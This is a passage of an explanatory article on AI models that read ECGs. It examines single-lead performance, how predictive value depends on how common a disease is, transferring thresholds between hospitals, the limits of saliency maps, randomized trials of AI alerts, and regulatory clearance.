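| ECGFounder | 0.890 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| ST-MEM | 0.876 | 0.527 | 0.499 | 0.671 |
| RELAY | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 0.815 |

The hospital scores are averages over 24 sets of labels, ranging from wave shapes to death. The device scores cover only heart rhythm and extra beats, which are easier to see in one lead, so a higher device score doesn't mean that the device recordings were better. The table also shows that models that perform similarly with twelve leads can perform very differently with one. ST-MEM scored only 0.016 below ECG-JEPA on full hospital ECGs but did no better than guessing on the handheld recordings.

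Part of the difficulty comes from how a model handles missing leads. Six of the seven published models require twelve traces, so the team had to fill the eleven missing ones with zeros. A detached electrode can produce the same flat line, so the model can't distinguish a lead that was never recorded from one whose recording failed. RELAY processes only the leads that are present. In a controlled test, filling the missing leads with zeros during both pretraining and testing lowered RELAY's AUC by about 0.06 compared with leaving them out.

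The patch's position on the chest also doesn't match any of the twelve standard leads, so for most of the published models, the team had to choose which lead to enter its recordings as. The choice affected the results even though the recordings were identical. ECGFounder's AUC was 0.739 when the team entered them as V1 and 0.516 when they entered them as aVR. ST-MEM's ranged from 0.500 to 0.820 depending on the lead.

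These models had no training on single leads, and such training can help a lot. Coppola and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which scores differed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two when teams knew in advance which leads they would get. But the two-lead recordings came from hospital ECGs, and the competition covered only conditions that doctors define by the ECG. Networks that other researchers had trained on lead I from hospital ECGs still lost accuracy on smartwatch and handheld recordings. The press release doesn't specify whether the Scripps team trained its single-lead detectors on one lead or removed the other leads only for the test.

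Quer's team hopes to test ECG-CLIP on wearable devices next. Suitable labels will be hard to find, because almost all public device recordings are labeled only for rhythm. Oikonomou and colleagues had the same problem with structural heart disease, so they pretrained Wearable-Echo-FM on ultrasound reports. For heart attacks, researchers would need watch ECGs recorded around the time of the attack and a diagnosis confirmed in the hospital. They would also need recordings from people with chest pain who turned out not to be having a heart attack, since a watch would have to distinguish them from people who were.

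## Deciding whether such a detector is ready for patients

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks patients, but a hospital has to decide whom to test further. To do that, it sets a threshold and treats every higher score as an alarm. How useful those alarms are depends on the threshold and how common the disease is among the hospital's patients.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

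Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the detector flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of alarms that are correct.

Yu and colleagues measured all three when they tested CardioLoom on cardiac amyloidosis. They used validation ECGs to choose a threshold with a specificity of at least 99%, then applied it unchanged to the test ECGs.

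| | ECGs from patients with amyloidosis | Other ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 57 | 1,220 |
| No alarm | 58 | 106,838 |

The detector flagged 57 of the 115 ECGs from patients with amyloidosis, a sensitivity of 49.6%, and correctly left 106,838 of the 108,058 other ECGs unflagged, a specificity of 98.9%. Only 57 of the 1,277 ECGs it flagged came from patients with amyloidosis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4.5%. The PPV was low because the test set had about 940 other ECGs for each one from a patient with amyloidosis, so even a false alarm rate of 1.1% produced far more false alarms than correct ones.

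If p is the share of ECGs that are positive, then:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The next table applies CardioLoom's sensitivity and specificity to groups in which the disease is more or less common.

| Share with amyloidosis | PPV |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 0.11% (the test set) | 4.5% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 92% |

The first row shows what a hospital might see if it screened each patient once. Amyloidosis patients accounted for 0.11% of the test ECGs but only 0.03% of the patients (11 of 35,049), because they had about ten recordings each, compared with three for the average patient. However, doctors often miss amyloidosis, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

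A PPV of 70% would be very useful to a specialist clinic where 5% of patients have amyloidosis. Out of 1,000 patients, the detector would flag about 25 of the 50 with the disease and 11 without it. It would miss the other 25 who have it, so doctors couldn't use it to rule the disease out.

But the specificity would probably fall below 98.9% in such a clinic, because many patients without amyloidosis would have thick heart muscle for another reason. If the specificity fell to 90%, the PPV would be 21%. Yu and colleagues suggest testing the detector next on patients whom doctors are already considering for further tests, alongside their history, scans and blood markers.

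ATTRACTnet, a model for a common type of cardiac amyloidosis, shows how much the choice of patients affects PPV. PACE-CME, a medical education site, reports a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 92% in cross-validation. Among people without the disease, ATTRACTnet raised false alarms about seven times as often as CardioLoom, yet its PPV was 74%. Those figures imply that about 29% of the people in that evaluation had amyloidosis. ATTRACTnet also used more information than CardioLoom, including heart ultrasound measurements, demographic data and diagnosis codes for the disease's orthopedic signs, according to Radcliffe Cardiology's *AI Screening Improves ATTR-CM Diagnosis Rates*.

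### Whether reports help most with rare diseases

Quer expects ECG-CLIP to be particularly useful for rare diseases, where labeled ECGs are scarce. CardioLoom's results are the closest available test of that idea. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CardioLoom's frozen embeddings for each of five rare heart muscle diseases, and did the same for two signal-only models. They also trained a supervised control from scratch. The table gives the number of positive ECGs each model found at thresholds meant to give a specificity of at least 99%.

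| Disease | Positive ECGs | Patients | CardioLoom | DeepECG-SSL | ECG-FM | Supervised control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac amyloidosis | 115 | 11 | 57 | 34 | 39 | 43 |
| Noncompaction (spongy heart muscle) | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takotsubo (usually stress-related weakness) | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alcoholic cardiomyopathy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

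CardioLoom found the most positive ECGs for every disease, which is mildly encouraging. But its lead over the next-best model was only one or two ECGs in the last four rows, and it had no consistent advantage over all thresholds. Its AUPRC averaged 0.020 across the five diseases, compared with 0.022 for DeepECG-SSL and 0.021 for ECG-FM.

The amyloidosis result is also very imprecise because it depends on 11 patients. Yu and colleagues resampled patients and got 95% confidence intervals of 22% to 75% for CardioLoom's sensitivity and 0.8% to 8.9% for its PPV. Even the supervised control found more amyloidosis ECGs than either signal-only model, but with so few patients, that could easily be chance.

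A hospital that ran all five CardioLoom detectors on these ECGs would have received 67 correct alarms and 5,649 false ones. Even so, an ECG flagged by the amyloidosis detector was about 42 times as likely to come from a patient with the disease as an average ECG in the test set. That could justify a simple second check, such as looking through the patient's records, but probably not a biopsy.

ECG-CLIP's AUC for amyloidosis corresponds to catching roughly 43% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other patients. If amyloidosis were as rare as in CardioLoom's test set, fewer than 1% of flagged patients would have it. A hospital could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more cases. These problems remain even if the detector can be trained from ten positive examples.

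### Using the same threshold at another hospital

A threshold that works well at one hospital may work badly at another. Yu and colleagues tested this with a detector for a weakly pumping heart, which they defined as a left ventricle that pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. They chose the threshold at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, then used it at another Shanghai hospital, Shiyuan, and at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

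| Hospital | Share of ECGs positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongshan | 3.2% | 68.2% | 98.7% | About 64% |
| Shiyuan | 1.8% | 49.8% | 99.6% | 69.0% |
| Boston | 10.3% | 43.9% | 98.4% | 76.0% |

The PPV for Zhongshan is calculated from the other columns. A hospital that tracked only how many of its alarms were correct would think the detector worked better in Boston than in Shanghai, although it missed more than half of the positive ECGs in Boston.

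At Shiyuan, the sensitivity fell while the specificity rose, which suggests that the detector's scores were lower for everyone. If the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold there would restore the sensitivity to 68% and keep the specificity at about 98.5%, almost the same as at Zhongshan. In Boston, reaching the same sensitivity would reduce the specificity to about 93.5% and the PPV to around 55%, so the two groups there also seem to have been harder to tell apart.

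A threshold can also cause false alarms. The Zhongshan threshold for pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs) wrongly flagged about 10% of the ECGs from patients without the condition at Shiyuan, and 37% in Boston.

A hospital can choose a new threshold using its own labeled ECGs, but that won't help if the detector ranks patients badly. For the obstructive form of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, in which thick muscle blocks blood from leaving the heart, CardioLoom found only 6.7% of the positive ECGs in Boston. Its AUC there was 0.70, so any threshold that caught most cases would also have flagged a large share of patients without the disease. Differences in how the hospitals define the disease may have contributed to the poor results.

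The best threshold also depends on what the hospital uses the detector for. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, recommends favoring specificity when screening ordinary outpatients and sensitivity when patients already have symptoms or a high risk, because a missed disease may do these patients more harm.

### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map highlights the parts of an ECG that contributed most to a detector's score. The Scripps team made these maps for ECG-CLIP so that clinicians could see what the model relied on. HMP Global Learning Network describes this as a way to build trust. For anterior infarction, the maps highlighted the ST segments in leads V2 to V4, where cardiologists also look.

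There are several ways to make a saliency map. Yu and colleagues used integrated gradients for CardioLoom. This method starts from a flat line, gradually turns it into the patient's ECG, and measures how strongly the score responds to each voltage along the way:

attribution of voltage i = xᵢ × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path)

Here xᵢ is the voltage, f is the detector's score, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is how fast the score rises when only that voltage increases. If a voltage is 0.3 millivolts and the score rises by an average of 2 points per millivolt, its attribution is 0.6. All the attributions add up to the ECG's score minus the flat line's score. Yu and colleagues checked this sum and discarded maps that were off by more than 15%.

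The formula gives a voltage of zero an attribution of zero, no matter how much the model relies on it. A missing P wave may be the most important sign on an ECG, but if the trace is flat where the wave should be, a map made with this formula can't highlight the absence.

A map also shows which part of the ECG the model relied on, but not what it detected there. Suppose a hospital records most heart attack patients' ECGs in the emergency department, on a machine whose filter slightly distorts the ST segment. A detector that had learned to recognize the distortion could produce the same map as one that had learned to recognize a heart attack, but it would fail at a hospital with different machines.

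The choice of examples can also make maps look more convincing. CardioLoom's maps came from positive ECGs that the detector had classified correctly, and clinicians picked six of 149 for publication. The published maps left out any part of the ECG that counted against the diagnosis. Maps of false alarms and missed cases would be more useful for finding faults.

A better test would be to lower a raised ST segment to the baseline, leave the rest of the ECG unchanged, and see whether the heart attack score falls. Researchers could also add the distortion from another machine's filter to a normal ECG and see whether the score rises. For amyloidosis, a plausible map would be even weaker evidence, because cardiologists have no equally clear sign to compare it with.

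### Randomized trials of detectors for a weakly pumping heart

Even an accurate detector may not help patients, because doctors may ignore its alarms or already know about the disease. Researchers can test whether it helps by running a randomized trial, in which chance decides which doctors or patients get the AI's results.

Most of this evidence concerns low ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps weakly. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials with 37,467 participants. AI screening raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). Doctors had to screen about 204 people to find one additional case. In the two trials where doctors decided whom to scan, they ordered about as many heart ultrasounds with the AI as without it.

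The largest of the three was the American EAGLE trial, published as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). It randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to see the AI's results or to work as usual. Among 22,641 patients, doctors newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of those whose teams saw the results and in 1.6% of the others.

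*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, none of them under a cardiologist's care. Doctors in the intervention group got an on-screen alert when the AI rated a patient high-risk. They newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients within 30 days, compared with 1.1% in the control group. Death rates within 30 days were about the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%, though that is a short time for an earlier diagnosis to save lives.

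It isn't clear how the alerts in Taiwan led to more diagnoses. Doctors scanned a smaller share of high-risk patients in the alert group (231 of 629) than in the control group (248 of 583), but 34% of the scans in the alert group found low ejection fraction, compared with 20% in the control group. Every high-risk patient triggered the same alert, so doctors couldn't have used it to choose which of them to scan. Tsai and colleagues found that alerted doctors consulted cardiologists more often, and the cardiologists may have been better at choosing whom to scan. However, the team looked at consultations only after seeing the data.

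Ahmed and colleagues give the AI's PPV as roughly 20% in EAGLE and 34% in Taiwan, but the Taiwanese figure covers only flagged patients who had a scan. EAGLE's 19.5% covers all flagged patients, and calculated the same way, Taiwan's figure is about 13%. Neither 19.5% nor 13% is a true PPV, because many flagged patients never had a scan and some of them may have had the disease.

The third trial, in Nigeria, involved women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that doctors found a weakly pumping heart in 4.1% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. But everyone in the AI group had a heart ultrasound at the start, as the protocol required. Scanning everyone would have found more cases even without AI, so this trial provides little evidence about whether the alarms help.

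Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the combined result as "low" in one part of their article and "high" in another. The lower rating is easier to defend because doctors knew which group they were in, and the number of diagnoses depended partly on whom they chose to scan. Two further trials had not reported results by September 2026.

### Trials of other AI alerts

The strongest claim of a benefit comes from another Taiwanese trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), which tested alerts for hospital patients at high risk of dying. It involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Eric Topol, a co-author of ECG-CLIP, wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that deaths from any cause within 90 days were 17% lower in the alert group. According to HCPLive (2024), the reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate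 was 31% lower with alerts. In that group, 0.2% of patients with alerts died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% without them.

A reduction in heart deaths of more than 90% is suspiciously large. Its confidence interval runs from 44% to 99%, which suggests that there were few such deaths. Several of the trial's authors also declared financial interests in the AI system. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggested in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the benefit may have come less from the predictions than from the extra time clinicians spent with the patients. A trial could test this by giving a second group of doctors alerts based on something simpler, such as age and blood pressure. This matters for ECG-CLIP because it also predicts death within 30 days.

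For heart attacks, the most relevant study is the ARISE trial, which tested alerts for attacks with a raised ST segment in 43,234 patients. Among emergency patients, the median time from arrival until doctors reopened the blocked artery with a balloon was 82 minutes when doctors got the alerts and 96 minutes when they didn't. This kind of benefit is more convincing because these patients need urgent treatment and the alert leads directly to it.

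A British trial of an AI stethoscope found no overall benefit. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 primary care practices to use the stethoscope or continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and a 15-second single-lead ECG, and its three algorithms already had regulatory approval. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the practices with the stethoscope, but the difference was not statistically significant.

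The main problem seems to have been that doctors seldom used the stethoscope. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so it reached fewer than 2% of those patients. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) also attributes the result to inconsistent use. Kelshiker and colleagues found higher detection rates where doctors used the stethoscope, but doctors may have used it when they already suspected heart disease. An ECG detector that runs automatically on every recording would not depend on doctors choosing to use it, though they could still ignore its alarms.

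The evidence is weaker for amyloidosis. The ATTRACTnet team's prospective trial was not randomized. It compared patients in the team's AI program with earlier patients and with others at the same clinics, who may have differed in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced ECG to Detect Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a randomized trial of an ECG-based tool, was listed as completed in May 2026. Its results should show much more clearly whether such alerts lead to more diagnoses.

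### The Imperial College tool

The report-trained model closest to clinical use may be one from Imperial College London. Its senior investigator, Fu Siong Ng, also helped lead the CardioLoom study. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*, the team trained the model on 10.6 million ECGs with their clinical reports, then adapted it using 72,475 ECGs linked to heart scans. They tested it on two groups of American patients.

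The charity's article gives the tool's sensitivity and AUC but not its specificity. The last column below shows the estimated share of patients without the condition whom the tool would wrongly flag, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Condition | Patients tested | Sensitivity | AUC | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly pumping heart | 5,442 | 77% | 0.86 | 22% |
| Weakly pumping heart | 61,520 | 81% | 0.90 | 18% |
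| Aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) | 5,442 | 90% | 0.85 | 43% |
| Aortic stenosis | 61,520 | 80% | 0.73 | 49% |

News coverage featured the 90% figure for valve disease. If these estimates are roughly right, the tool reached that figure by flagging more than four in ten patients with a healthy aortic valve. In the larger group, it would have flagged about half of such patients. At that rate, if 5% of patients had aortic stenosis, only about 8% of those flagged would have it. The results for detecting a weakly pumping heart are considerably better.

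Patients in Britain can wait months for a heart ultrasound. The team intends the tool to help decide who goes first, not to diagnose patients by itself. False alarms do less harm in that role because everyone in the queue is due for a scan anyway, but a patient wrongly rated as low-risk might wait longer.

The tool is now being tested on 590 patients from four hospitals in London and two in Bristol, according to the Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026). A study of that size can reveal a serious failure but can't measure sensitivity precisely. If 30 of the patients had a weakly pumping heart and the tool caught 24, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The team thinks routine use could be two years away. The Next Web's *An AI reads an ECG in two seconds* notes that the tool has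 not yet gone through regulatory approval and that no evidence so far shows it leads to earlier treatment or better outcomes.

### Regulatory clearance

No ECG model trained on cardiologists' reports appears to have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although companies don't always publish how they trained their products. The FDA has cleared similar models trained on other data.

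One is EchoNext, which learned from more than 700,000 ECGs paired with heart ultrasounds. The FDA cleared it on 8 June 2026, four months after receiving the application (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). This type of clearance requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that patients live longer or get treatment sooner. The evidence for EchoNext, as summarized by Innolitics (2026), was a retrospective study of 102,219 patients from four sites who had both an ECG and an ultrasound within 30 days.

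*FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the FDA's clearance of EchoNext covers six uses, including detecting severe thickening of the heart muscle of the kind amyloidosis causes. The company describes EchoNext as a way to choose patients for an ultrasound, not as a diagnosis by itself. According to Physics World, a trial in eight emergency departments was due to end in 2026, so the FDA may have made its decision before the trial's results were available.

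Eko Health also has clearance for a foundation model, which learned from more than four million heart sound and ECG recordings before the company adapted it to specific tasks. So pretraining on broad data doesn't prevent clearance, and learning from reports shouldn't either.

The larger difficulty with a model like ECG-CLIP may be testing all the detectors it makes possible. The EchoNext study measured sensitivity, specificity and predictive values separately for each of six conditions. If a hospital can build a new detector from a dozen positive ECGs, it could soon have 50 detectors, and each would need its own test on far more patients than it was trained on.

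### The validation ECG-CLIP still needs

Michael Ko, the study's co-first author, says that "rigorous validation in prospective clinical trials will be required" before anyone knows how well ECG-CLIP works in practice. In a prospective study, researchers fix the model and its threshold before they enroll patients and follow them. They can also decide in advance how to confirm each diagnosis, which avoids much of the uncertainty in hospital codes.

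For heart attacks, the team could randomly assign emergency patients to have their doctors alerted or not and measure the time to treatment, as ARISE did. It would also need to record how often alerts led to unnecessary procedures. Quer's team already plans to give the model more types of data to improve its performance in emergency departments.

A trial for amyloidosis would be much harder to run in a general hospital. Measuring a sensitivity of around 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 patients with the disease. If the disease were as rare there as among CardioLoom's test patients, the team would need to enroll roughly 306,000 people and have some way to find the cases the detector missed. In a clinic where 5% of patients have amyloidosis, about 1,900 patients would be enough, and many of them would be getting the confirming tests anyway.
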